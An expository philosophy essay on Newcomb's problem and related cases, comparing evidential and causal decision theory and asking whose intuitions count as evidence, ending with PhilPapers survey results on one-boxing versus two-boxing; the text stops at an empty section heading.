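# Whose intuitions count as evidence in decision theory: Newcomb's problem and similar cases

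## Newcomb's problem, the two rules for deciding, and what an intuition is

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Decision theorists often propose a general rule for choosing and test it on imagined cases, to see whether the choice it recommends seems right. Newcomb's problem is the most famous of these cases and the most awkward, because people who fully understand it find opposite choices obvious. Most decision theorists would take both of the boxes on offer, while most large public polls lean towards taking only one. If whether a choice seems right counts for or against a theory, someone has to explain whose judgment counts and why.

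### The problem and where it came from

Two boxes are in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and you keep what is inside. Before you came in, a predictor with an excellent record studied you and predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. Nobody will touch the boxes again until you choose, and you know all of this.

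William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalled that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas and would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of the problem from a mutual friend, Martin Kruskal, at what he later called "the most consequential party I have attended" (*Thinking Inside the Boxes*, Slate, 2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which was the first discussion of it in print.

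The wider public learned of Newcomb's problem from Martin Gardner's July 1973 column in *Scientific American*. Gardner received a great many letters and passed more than 650 pages of them to Nozick, whose reply fills most of the follow-up column of March 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Nozick's own statement of the case differs a little from the one above. He gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and asked only that you have "enormous confidence" in it. He also closed a loophole by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that you will leave your choice to chance, say by tossing a coin.

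In the 1969 essay, Nozick reported trying the problem on a large number of friends and students. "To almost everyone it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done," he wrote. But these people divided almost evenly, and many on each side thought the other half were just being silly. This was an informal impression, and he gave no numbers, but the disagreement he described is unusual because people who disagree about a hard question usually admit that it is hard.

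### What each rule makes of the boxes

The possible winnings are not in dispute:

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To value a row, you multiply each amount by the probability of its column and add the results. The two main theories differ on which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. On this rule you ask how likely the million is *given that you take one box*, and then how likely it is *given that you take both*. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and for people who take two, and suppose that each extra dollar matters to you as much as the last. Then:

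- one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000
- two-boxing is worth R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The two payoffs are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy, so R = 0.5005. EDT therefore favours one box even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the same threshold themselves.

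Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, although EDT would then value one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one box, though neither he nor Nozick gives a count.

Neal also notes that the R in the calculation has to be *your* probability that the predictor got you right, given everything you know about yourself. Short statements of the problem tend to omit this condition. In a published vignette he uses as an example, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then favours taking both boxes too. Since the two theories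 agree about her case, her choice is no evidence about which of them is correct. A judgement about Newcomb's problem bears on the theories only if the person judging has in mind a case where the theories disagree.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Your choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box. So whatever probability p you give to the million being there, the same p belongs in both calculations:

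- one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing is worth p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which simplifies to p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p. If you are nearly sure that the opaque box is empty (p = 0.01), one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If you are nearly sure that it is full (p = 0.99), the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $991,000. Nozick illustrated the idea by imagining that the back of the opaque box is transparent and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. In Slate's version, that person is your wife, and she wants you to take both boxes whatever she sees.

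One-boxers often hear the argument for taking both boxes as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and several of Gardner's readers did. Nozick corrected them, explaining that a person who accepts the argument expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it right to take both boxes. The two sides disagree about whether the value of an act should depend on what the act *indicates* about the state of the world or only on what it *brings about*. Neither side has made an arithmetic mistake or misunderstood how the predictor works. Thinking more about the boxes doesn't usually change people's minds, so philosophers looked for other cases in which an act indicates something it doesn't bring about.

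### A smoker and a copy

The case that did most damage to EDT concerns smoking. In Andy Egan's version (*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, 2005), Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated in her world, but only because a single underlying condition, a lesion in most tellings, tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would enjoy smoking whether or not she has cancer. Some invented numbers show the likeness to Newcomb's problem. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to her, cancer is worth −100, and half of smokers get cancer, compared with a tenth of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is worth 1 − 50 = −49 and abstaining is worth −10, so she should abstain. Under CDT, her chance of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is exactly 1 better. Abstaining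 would spare her bad news but wouldn't make her any healthier. Egan thinks it clear that she should smoke, and most people who write about the case agree.

Nozick had used a similar case in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that inclines people to scholarship and kills them in their mid-thirties. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and was sure that everyone would agree, but not quite everyone does. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *The Smoking Lesion* held that Susan should not smoke, and argued for this by supposing that the correlation had been perfect so far, even among people who knew about the lesion. Another LessWrong discussion, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample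 to CDT*, raises a different objection. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by making them like smoking, and Susan already knows that she likes it, then her decision gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also lets her smoke and the case does not separate the theories. To use the case against EDT, one has to stipulate that her choice is still evidence about the lesion after she has taken her own tastes into account.

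In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, intuition often favors EDT instead. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $5; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose that the other player is a perfect copy of you, who reasons exactly as you do, and that you care only about your own winnings. If you cooperate, you can conclude that your copy does too. Under EDT, you therefore compare $5 with $1 and cooperate. Under CDT, you treat your copy's choice as something you cannot influence. For any fixed probability p that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 5p and defecting is worth 10p + (1 − p), which is always larger, so you defect. Many people find cooperating plainly sensible, since the players will certainly act alike and both do better by cooperating. Neal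 is among those who disagree. He thinks defecting is correct for someone who really has no motive besides his own payoff.

Nothing stops one person from holding both of the popular judgements:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | abstain | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | smoke | defect |
| A person with both popular judgements | either | smoke | cooperate |

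Someone who would smoke and cooperate rejects EDT's answer in the first case and CDT's in the second, whether she takes one box or two. She may be responding to a real difference between the cases, for example that a copy reasons as she does and a lesion does not reason at all, so it would be hasty to call her confused. Researchers have since proposed theories that use this difference, including functional decision theory, which is related to the rules in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. Nozick warned against settling a difficult case by pointing to a similar but clear one, because whatever makes one clear and the other difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently. He thought that anyone who argues from a parallel case must explain why the difficult case is less clear without giving such a reason. He applied this requirement equally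 to his own examples and to those that one-boxers had sent in.

Egan's own position is an actual example of the mixed judgement. He rejected EDT because of Susan's case. He then described Paul, who can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan judged that pressing it is irrational but that CDT endorses it, so he gave up CDT too. He wrote that he wished he had another theory to offer in its place.

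If Nozick was right, changing the prizes in Newcomb's problem has a similar effect on less theoretical people. According to Slate, he observed that even resolute two-boxers take one box when the visible $1,000 shrinks to $1, and that nearly all one-boxers take both when it grows to $900,000. CDT doesn't support the first switch, because taking both boxes still gains a dollar. EDT doesn't support the second if the predictor is right 99% of the time, because one-boxing still has an expected value of $990,000, against $910,000 for two-boxing. Nozick concluded that nobody is completely confident in either argument, and by the 1990s he thought that both should carry some weight. Some people may instead switch because they dislike risk or don't care about a dollar.

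### What an intuition is

A person has an intuition, in the sense that matters for these arguments, when a proposition seems true to them and they have not derived it from an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* gives the examples that nothing can be red and green all over at once and that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. People also call a veteran nurse's sense that a baby has an infection an intuition, but that sense rests on long experience of babies, and a laboratory can check it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is. David Lewis thought that intuitions were simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some might be tendencies that incline us towards a belief without making us hold it. George Bealer insisted that there is a distinct experience in which something "just seems true", and Timothy Williamson replied that he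 finds in himself only an inclination to believe.

A seeming can persist after a person has come to believe the opposite. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to people who have measured both. Similarly, a convinced two-boxer can feel drawn to taking one box for the rest of her career. People's answers to Newcomb's problem are therefore an imperfect record of what seems true to them. A large number of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner had multiplied the prizes by the probabilities and reported the option that came out ahead, and many of them saw no puzzle at all. A tally of the letters counts them together with any reader who knew at once, without calculating, that she would take the single box.

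Intuitions also differ in what they are about. A verdict intuition is about what to choose in a particular case, such as Egan's intuition that Susan should smoke. A principle intuition is about a general reason or rule for choosing. The standard example is the dominance principle, that you should choose one act over another if it leaves you better off however things stand. Another is the idea, central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at signs of one. EDT also has an attractive principle, that you should weigh each outcome of an act by how likely it is if you perform that act. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), traces philosophers' interest in Newcomb's problem to this conflict between two attractive principles.

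In practice each kind of intuition supports the other, as the history of dominance shows. Applied without limits, the principle is absurd. A student who hates revision is happier not revising if she is going to pass, and happier not revising if she is going to fail, so by dominance she should never revise. The obvious repair is to apply the principle only where your choice leaves the probabilities of the possible situations unchanged. That solves the student's case, but it also blocks the argument for two-boxing, because the million is much likelier if you take one box. Many of Gardner's readers proposed this repair. Nozick had formulated it himself in the 1969 essay and then rejected it, partly because of the man choosing between scholarship and baseball. That man's choice changes the probability that he carries the gene, yet it seems ridiculous for him to choose baseball for that reason.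 Nozick instead applied dominance unless your choice *influences* which situation obtains. This rules out dominance for the student, whose revision influences whether she passes, but not for the man, whose choice has no influence on whether he carries the gene. Under this version, you should take both boxes. A good part of the case for a general rule, and therefore for an answer to Newcomb's problem, rests on readers' intuitions about the baseball story.

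Anyone who argues in this way has to answer three questions. One is whether such judgements are evidence at all. Smoking seems fine to Egan, but that is a fact about Egan, and it takes some argument to draw a conclusion from it about what is rational for Susan.

If the judgements are evidence, it matters whose are reliable. Bealer regarded the broad agreement in people's intuitions about simple concrete cases as one of the most impressive facts about human thought. Newcomb's problem is a concrete case, but Nozick's friends and students split evenly over it. If the question has a single right answer, at least half of them were wrong. Training in decision theory might improve a person's judgement or only bring it closer to her teachers'.

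Opening the boxes will not settle the dispute, because two-boxers already concede that one-boxers go home richer. Neal blames the long stalemate on the fantastic way people usually tell the story. He describes versions that a well-funded experimenter could run, and hopes they will make it clear to everyone that taking both boxes is correct. But a judgement about which choice is correct is still a verdict intuition, even when the case is realistic and the answer seems clear. To show that this intuition deserves more trust than the ones it replaces, he would need a test of reliability other than agreement with the theory he prefers.

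## Whether a judgement about a case can be evidence for a theory

Most decision theorists let facts such as Egan's approval of Susan's smoking count for or against a theory. The usual account of how they count is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described in the 1950s for rules of reasoning and that John Rawls later named and made standard in moral philosophy. You begin with principles and verdicts that seem right. Where they conflict, you give up whichever you are less sure of, and you continue until no conflicts remain. Any principle or verdict may have to go, and those that survive support each other.

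### The psychopath button in numbers

Egan's argument about Paul and the button fits this method well. It has three premises:

1. The correct theory of rational choice never endorses an irrational act.
2. CDT endorses pressing the button.
3. It is irrational for Paul to press it.

If all three are true, CDT is not the correct theory. Egan had earlier accepted an argument of the same form against EDT, which used Susan's abstaining instead of Paul's pressing.

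Egan gives numbers only for a companion case. Mary is thinking of shooting Alfred, and she values hitting him at 10, missing him at −10 and not shooting at 0. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that causes murderous tendencies and ruins their aim at the critical moment. Egan says that the button works in a relevantly similar way, so the same numbers can be used for Paul: 10 for surviving in a world without psychopaths, −10 for dying, and 0 for leaving the button alone. If q is the probability that Paul is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q, or 10 − 20q.

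The theories differ over which q to use. Suppose Paul thinks he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 2% likely if he doesn't, and is now almost sure that he won't press. Under CDT he uses his present probability, about 2%, so pressing is worth 9.6 and he should press. Under EDT he uses his probability given that he presses, 90%, so pressing is worth −8 and he should not press.

Egan offers a principle as well as the verdict. He says it is irrational to choose the option you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, at least when the payoffs are like these. He supports the principle with further cases. In one, an infallible oracle tells you that a rabid dog will bite you, and Egan says you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison the neighbours' dogs. In a footnote he concedes that some people lack a clear intuition about Mary, but he says that "pretty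 much everyone" seems to have one about Paul and that he needs only one successful case. He cites no survey of these intuitions.

*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends CDT, but says that many philosophers thought CDT more successful than EDT until recently, when cases like Paul's changed that and prompted many modified theories.

Several causal theorists deny premise 2. Wolfgang Schwarz holds that a rational agent who follows CDT would not decide to press, but would become undecided and unsure whether she is a psychopath. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he gets evidence that he is a psychopath, so q rises and pressing looks worse. When q reaches 50%, pressing and refraining are both worth 0, and he has no reason to lean further either way. With the figures above, he becomes indifferent when he is about 55% likely to press. If dying were worth −100 instead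 of −10, he would become indifferent at about 8%.

James Joyce, a philosopher who has done much to develop CDT, defends a version of this reply. He argues that Paul should not act on his first calculation, because his own leanings are readily available evidence about himself and he has not yet used all of it. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) reached a similar conclusion from the principle that nobody who decides rationally should expect, in advance, to regret the choice later. One-boxers can foresee regret, since after looking inside the opaque box they will wish they had also taken the $1,000. He argued that standard EDT violates the principle and standard CDT does not, but he found both theories unsatisfactory and devised a new one, in which deliberation can end in a mixed decision that gives some probability to each act.

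These replies save less of the intuition than they seem to. A Paul who has reached the balance point may still press, because both acts are then worth the same to him, but Egan's readers presumably felt that pressing is simply a mistake. Joyce can agree with them if they objected only to the rashness of a Paul who presses without thinking about what pressing would indicate about him, but not if they would still object to a Paul who had thought it all through. We can't tell which objection they had just from their verdict that Paul shouldn't press.

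Other philosophers question how much weight premise 3 deserves. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not already refute CDT, then Egan's do not either, because a two-boxer has already accepted an act that is terrible news about her winnings. This argument seems too quick. Taking both boxes doesn't cause the opaque box to be empty, whereas pressing the button does cause Paul's death if he is a psychopath, and Egan's principle is about what an act causes. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that people may refuse to press because they dislike gambling with their lives. Counterexamples that depend on risk aversion are older than CDT, and causal theorists can treat this one as they treat those, either by adopting a version of CDT that permits risk aversion or by explaining the intuition away.

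An intuition about Paul could be evidence against the causal part of CDT, against the way it handles risk, or only against a careless application of it. Reflective equilibrium lets each theorist revise whatever she is least attached to, and those who replied to Egan revised different things. A committed one-boxer and a committed two-boxer could each end up with a coherent set of principles and verdicts. If Newcomb's problem has one right answer, neither could tell from the coherence of her views whether she had found it.

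### Nozick's compromise

Nozick eventually treated the pull of both arguments as evidence that both have something right. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed to score each act by a weighted sum of its causal and evidential expected values. (He added a third term for what an act symbolises, which matters little here.) He meant the weights to measure how much legitimate force each rule has, not to express doubt about which rule is correct.

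The argument runs roughly as follows. Almost everyone feels some pull from each side, since even people with settled views change their choice when the prizes change. The best explanation is that both kinds of reason have force, so a theory of rational choice should give weight to both.

It is easy to work out what the proposal implies for the boxes. Let w be the weight on evidential value, with 1 − w on causal value, and let t be the visible sum. Two-boxing is better by t in causal value. One-boxing is better by (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − t in evidential value, where R is again the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing therefore has the higher score when w is greater than t ÷ ((2R − 1) × 1,000,000). For a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

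| Visible sum | Evidential weight above which you take one box |
|---|---|
| $1 | about one in a million |
| $1,000 | about 0.1% |
| $900,000 | about 92% |

Anyone who gives evidential value a weight between 0.1% and 92% takes one box in the standard problem and both when the visible sum is $900,000, which is what Nozick said nearly all one-boxers do. Mixing the rules accounts less well for resolute two-boxers. To take both boxes when the visible sum is $1,000 but only one when it is $1, a person must give evidential value a weight between a millionth and a thousandth, which is hardly a compromise between two respectable considerations. Mixing the rules in dollars therefore makes nearly everybody a one-boxer in the standard problem.

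The premise about explanation is the weak one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer after you measure them, but nobody who has measured them concludes that it is slightly longer. People might feel drawn to both arguments because both are partly right, or because one is right and the other resembles good reasoning from ordinary life. We can't tell which from the attraction alone. We also can't use it to work out how much weight each argument deserves, unless the strength of a person's feeling is a guide to the strength of the reason behind it.

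### What familiar decisions can show

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that even if our reactions to strange cases are unreliable, we can't turn to ordinary cases for evidence. An intuition can favour one theory over another only if the theories disagree about the case, and in normal circumstances CDT and EDT require the same acts. Taking an aspirin for a headache, for example, is evidence that the headache will improve and also helps cause the improvement, so it fits both theories. The theories can disagree only if an act is correlated with an outcome it doesn't cause, and the correlation must remain given everything the agent knows about her own motives. Few everyday decisions clearly meet these conditions.

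One could answer that we have intuitions about the reasons for familiar decisions as well as about the acts. If asked why she took the aspirin, the woman will say that it gets rid of headaches, not that people who take aspirin tend to feel better. Her answer looks like support for CDT, and it does show how people naturally describe their choices. But in her experience, whatever caused relief also indicated it, so she has never had to decide which she was going by. Horwich's point still holds, although it is harder to apply to reasons than to choices.

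Horwich did not think the dispute was hopeless, and he rejected the causal approach on four other grounds: it is more complex, it allows situations in which every possible act would be irrational, it contains an arbitrary bias about time, and it separates what you ought to do from what you ought to hope for. Paul's case illustrates the worry about irrational acts. If he settles on refraining, his probability of being a psychopath falls to 2% and pressing looks better by 9.6. If he settles on pressing, the probability rises to 90% and refraining looks better by 8. Newcomb's problem illustrates the gap between doing and hoping, since a two-boxer thinks she ought to take both boxes but should hope to learn that she is about to take one.

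None of these four objections depends on a verdict about a case. But causal theorists will not agree that the time bias is arbitrary, because our choices affect the future but not the past. They will also say that hoping and choosing are different things, so someone can hope to do one thing and choose another. Horwich has moved the disagreement from intuitions about cases to intuitions about principles, and it isn't obvious that people agree more about principles.

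### Verdicts as signs of reasons

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on decision theory and on choice under deep uncertainty, thinks philosophers are right to move from verdicts to reasons, but that most don't go far enough. He imagines a clever friend at a casino who can't work out the odds of a dice game because its rules are too complicated. Playing still seems to the friend like the thing to do, so the friend concludes that the winning outcomes must deserve a higher probability. The friend is using a conclusion about whether to play to justify the beliefs that were supposed to support that conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who adopts a decision theory because it gives intuitive answers makes a milder version of the same mistake.

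He argues that to judge that you should do A is only to claim that you have decisive reasons to do A, where a reason is a consideration about the situation that makes an act worth choosing. Any support the judgement provides therefore comes from those reasons, and counting it alongside them would count the same support twice. A statement such as "if A would certainly have better consequences than B, prefer A" is different, because it seems compelling without claiming that some deeper reason lies behind it.

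On DiGiovanni's account, a reason may be vague or concern a single situation, as long as it identifies why some act is worth choosing, so he is not favouring general rules over particular cases. He allows that verdicts are useful for finding reasons, and he accepts going back and forth between cases and principles to discover what might matter. He objects to reflective equilibrium only when a verdict is supposed to support a theory directly.

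DiGiovanni shares the popular verdicts on the smoking lesion and the copy, that Susan should smoke and that you should cooperate with your copy, but he examines the reasons for them. He traces the first to the thought that deciding is not about managing the news, and the second to the thought that your copy is logically guaranteed to do what you do, even though you can't physically affect it. But relying on that guarantee sounds like more news management. If he can't explain how it differs, and the independent case for evidential decision theory (EDT) is strong enough, he may have to accept news management after all. Functional decision theory (FDT), the rule that you should choose as if setting the output of every copy or accurate prediction of your decision procedure, offers a way out, because on that view you are in some sense all the copies of your procedure at once. DiGiovanni asks whether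 he really is an algorithm, and suspects that many supporters of FDT say yes because they want to cooperate. He thinks this reverses the proper order, since one's idea of what a decision-maker is should shape the verdict about the copy.

DiGiovanni thinks that whether an intuition needs to be reliable depends on how someone is using it. Some intuitions are predictions. A grandmaster's feeling that White stands better in a chess position is good evidence that White does, because she has analysed a great many positions and found out who won. A beginner's feeling is weak evidence because he lacks that experience. Other intuitions express a standard, such as the intuition that it seems arbitrary to give some outcomes higher probabilities than others when all you know is the list of outcomes. According to DiGiovanni, someone who says this isn't predicting anything, so it would be a category error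 to ask for her track record, though you may reject her standard on other grounds.

One objection is that verdicts may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. A strong feeling in favour of cooperating with a copy, for example, may be a sign of a reason to cooperate that neither EDT nor FDT has captured. DiGiovanni accepts that we have probably missed some reasons. But anyone who relies on the verdict in this way is predicting that, with enough time to think, the reasons they found would on balance favour this act. That prediction needs support, which could come from rich feedback on many similar questions, such as the grandmaster has had, or from checking earlier guesses about missing reasons and finding them mostly right. DiGiovanni says he would take well-designed studies of this seriously, but he hasn't seen anyone produce such a record for their verdicts. Until someone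 does, a feeling that remains after a long search for reasons may just as well reflect a bad reason or something irrelevant.

He is right, I think most readers will agree, that the burden falls on whoever relies on the feeling.

People rarely learn whether they chose well in problems like these, and in Newcomb's problem the winnings do not settle it. It is less clear that standards are exempt from the demand for reliability. People find both "Don't manage the news" and "weigh each outcome by how likely it is if you act" compelling without further support, yet the two conflict in Susan's case. If there is a fact about which is correct, then what some people find compelling has misled them, and it is fair to ask who is misled less often. If there is no such fact, the question of reliability no longer arises, but we also cannot hope to find out which theory is true.

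Verdicts can also be hard to separate from reasons. The reason not to press the button seems to be that pressing it would probably kill Paul. This is true only if judged by what Paul will believe once he has pressed, and false if judged by what he believes now. Stating the reason makes the dispute between EDT and CDT easier to see but doesn't settle it.

A counterexample can come closer to what DiGiovanni asks for. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed described a case in which, he argued, CDT violates the principles that motivated it. Causal theorists could avoid this only by changing the theory so that it entails incompatibilism, the doctrine that nobody chooses freely if the past and the laws of nature settle everything. Readers don't need an intuition about what to choose in the case, but they still have to decide whether incompatibilism is an unacceptable consequence,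 and Ahmed invites them to conclude that it is.

### Whether anyone uses intuitions as evidence

Some philosophers think the discussion rests on a false picture of how philosophy works. Herman Cappelen argued in 2012 that philosophers do not rely on intuitions as evidence at all, and Max Deutsch argued in 2015 that they support their judgements about cases with arguments. Egan's argument needs the premise that it is irrational for Paul to press the button, which is a claim about Paul rather than about how the case seems to people. On this view, it makes no difference to the argument whether that premise is also intuitive.

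A judgement about a case can change because of an argument, as Judith Jarvis Thomson's did about a runaway tram. The tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Thomson had long thought that the bystander may divert it, but by 2008 she no longer did. Alexander Friedman had persuaded her that the reason nobody had found a satisfactory account of what would make this permissible is that none exists. She did not report that the case had begun to feel different.

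Intuitions can still guide inquiry. August Kekulé is said to have thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail, but the dream was not chemists' reason for accepting the structure. R. M. Hare took a similar view of ordinary moral opinions: "They do not supply an argument, but they make us look for one." This is close to DiGiovanni's position, although DiGiovanni is saying how philosophers ought to argue, while Cappelen is describing how they do argue.

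Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, also deny that intuitions are evidence, and they argue from how people treat each other's intuitions. If a friend with good eyesight tells you that she sees rain, you take an umbrella. If she tells you that a philosophical claim seems true to her, you do not usually adopt it, however strongly she feels and however many others agree with her. If people treated intuitions as evidence, they would not care so much whose intuitions they were. An intuition also cannot serve as a premise in the way a belief does, because a person can find a claim intuitive while giving it no credence. For example, many people still find it intuitive that every property has a set of all the things that possess it, even though they know that Bertrand Russell refuted this. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux conclude that intuitions are inclinations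 to believe. These inclinations make a premise persuasive to people who share them, which explains why philosophers use intuitive premises so often.

Egan's footnote is an awkward example for this account, since he seems to care that nearly everyone shares his reaction to Paul. A defender could reply that he was only checking whether his readers would grant him the premise, and what he wrote fits either reading. In any case, the argument concerns how philosophers treat intuitions, which Earlenbaugh and Molyneux themselves distinguish from whether intuitions are evidence. An experienced police officer's hunch may be a good sign of guilt even if she and her colleagues ignore it. Philosophers could likewise be ignoring good evidence, or they could be right to ignore intuitions.

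### When it matters whose intuitions they are

The question of whose intuitions count matters most to someone who treats a verdict as a sign of something else, either the correct theory or a reason nobody has stated. She needs grounds for thinking that the people who have the intuition tend to be right, and she should trust it less if equally well-placed people have the opposite one. This applies to anyone who uses reflective equilibrium to find a truth that is the same for everyone, and to anyone who uses verdicts as predictions about missing reasons, which is the use DiGiovanni allows. Nozick's compromise also depends on whose intuitions count, because someone has to specify whose sense of the two arguments sets the weights.

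A person can also use reflective equilibrium only to put her own commitments in order. Other people's verdicts then matter only if they draw her attention to something she missed, and two people who reach different conclusions need not think that either has made a mistake. The intuitions DiGiovanni regards as standards are similar. He would not ask how reliable a person is before letting her reject an arbitrary probability, but he would still have to say what follows when someone else finds the same probability acceptable.

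If Cappelen is right, no group's intuitions have special authority, because philosophers weren't using anyone's intuitions as evidence. In practice, an author still has to decide which premises to take for granted. Decision theorists writing for each other can often assume that one should take both boxes, but an author whose readers mostly take one box has to argue for taking both.

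## Polls of philosophers, decision theorists and the public

Nozick had only an impression of how his friends and students divided over Newcomb's problem. There are now counts of the answers given by professional philosophers, their students, magazine readers and the audience of a YouTube channel. These counts are fairly good evidence that decision theorists and the public tend to favor opposite answers, but poor evidence about why.

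### How Bourget and Chalmers polled philosophers

David Bourget and David Chalmers have run two large surveys of their fellow philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In November 2009 they put 30 questions to the faculty of 99 departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 931 people answered. In the autumn of 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers around the world to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

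PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the full question as "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" The question did not describe the boxes or state the prizes or the predictor's accuracy, so respondents answered about whichever version they remembered. They could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the published figures combine the two. They could also reply that they were undecided, that there is no fact of the matter, or that they did not know the problem well enough. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the answers they offered were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

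Bourget and Chalmers also did not specify whether respondents to the Newcomb question should say what one ought to do or what they would do. They did specify this for the trolley problem ("what ought one do?") and the experience machine ("would you enter?"). A philosopher who thinks it rational to take both boxes, but suspects she would take only one if the money were real, could honestly have given either answer.

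In 2009, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of the 931 philosophers (31.4%) favoured two boxes and 198 (21.3%) favoured one. The remaining 441, who took neither side, include everyone who skipped the question or did not know the problem. For 2020, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives 39.0% for two boxes, 31.2% for one and 30.8% for other replies. These percentages are based on 1,071 people and exclude the 714 respondents who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. More respondents were excluded for this question than for any of the other 39 main questions.

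The overall division among philosophers barely changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. One-boxing appears to have risen by ten points only because the 2009 percentages include people who did not know the problem and the 2020 percentages leave them out. When Bourget and Chalmers counted the 2020 answers in the old way, and only at departments like those of 2009, one-boxing had gone from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. Among philosophers who answered both times, support for one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7% and support for two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%.

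Philosophers as a whole lean towards two boxes, but not by much. To allow comparison with groups who had to pick a side, the figures here leave out philosophers who did not, including the few in 2020 who endorsed both answers. Of the 1,071 respondents in 2020, 329 (30.72%) endorsed only one-boxing and 412 (38.47%) endorsed only two-boxing. Among those who picked a side, 44% were therefore one-boxers and 56% two-boxers. The same calculation for 2009, with 198 one-boxers and 292 two-boxers, puts the one-boxers' share at 40%.

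### Decision theorists

Specialists in decision theory favour two boxes much more strongly than philosophers in general. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the answers by field, including those of 48 respondents who named decision theory as one of their specialities. Of these, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, which must mean 10 and 35 people. (The post gives the difference as 58 points, but 73 minus 21 is 52.) The post's figures for philosophers in general match those on the survey's own site. Bourget and Chalmers also found that decision theorists' preference for two boxes was one of the largest differences between specialists and other philosophers on any question.

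Forty-eight people is a small sample. A rough 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of n runs 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) either side of p. For the two-boxers:

- √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 48) is about 0.064
- 1.96 × 0.064 is about 0.126
- the interval runs from about 60% to about 86%

For the one-boxers, the same formula gives an interval of roughly 9% to 32%. The two-boxers' entire interval is well above the 39% for philosophers in general, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Of the decision theorists who chose a side, about 78% chose two boxes.

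The interval accounts only for sampling error, as if the 48 were a random sample, and not for any difference in views between decision theorists who answered the survey and those who didn't. The post also gives figures for 22 decision theorists at departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, of whom 23% favoured one box and 73% two. Most of them are presumably also among the 48, so the agreement between the two results adds little evidence.

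The post's author thinks that decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong". The survey can't show whether that is true, or whether studying decision theory made these people two-boxers or two-boxers were more inclined to study it.

### Students, other fields and religion

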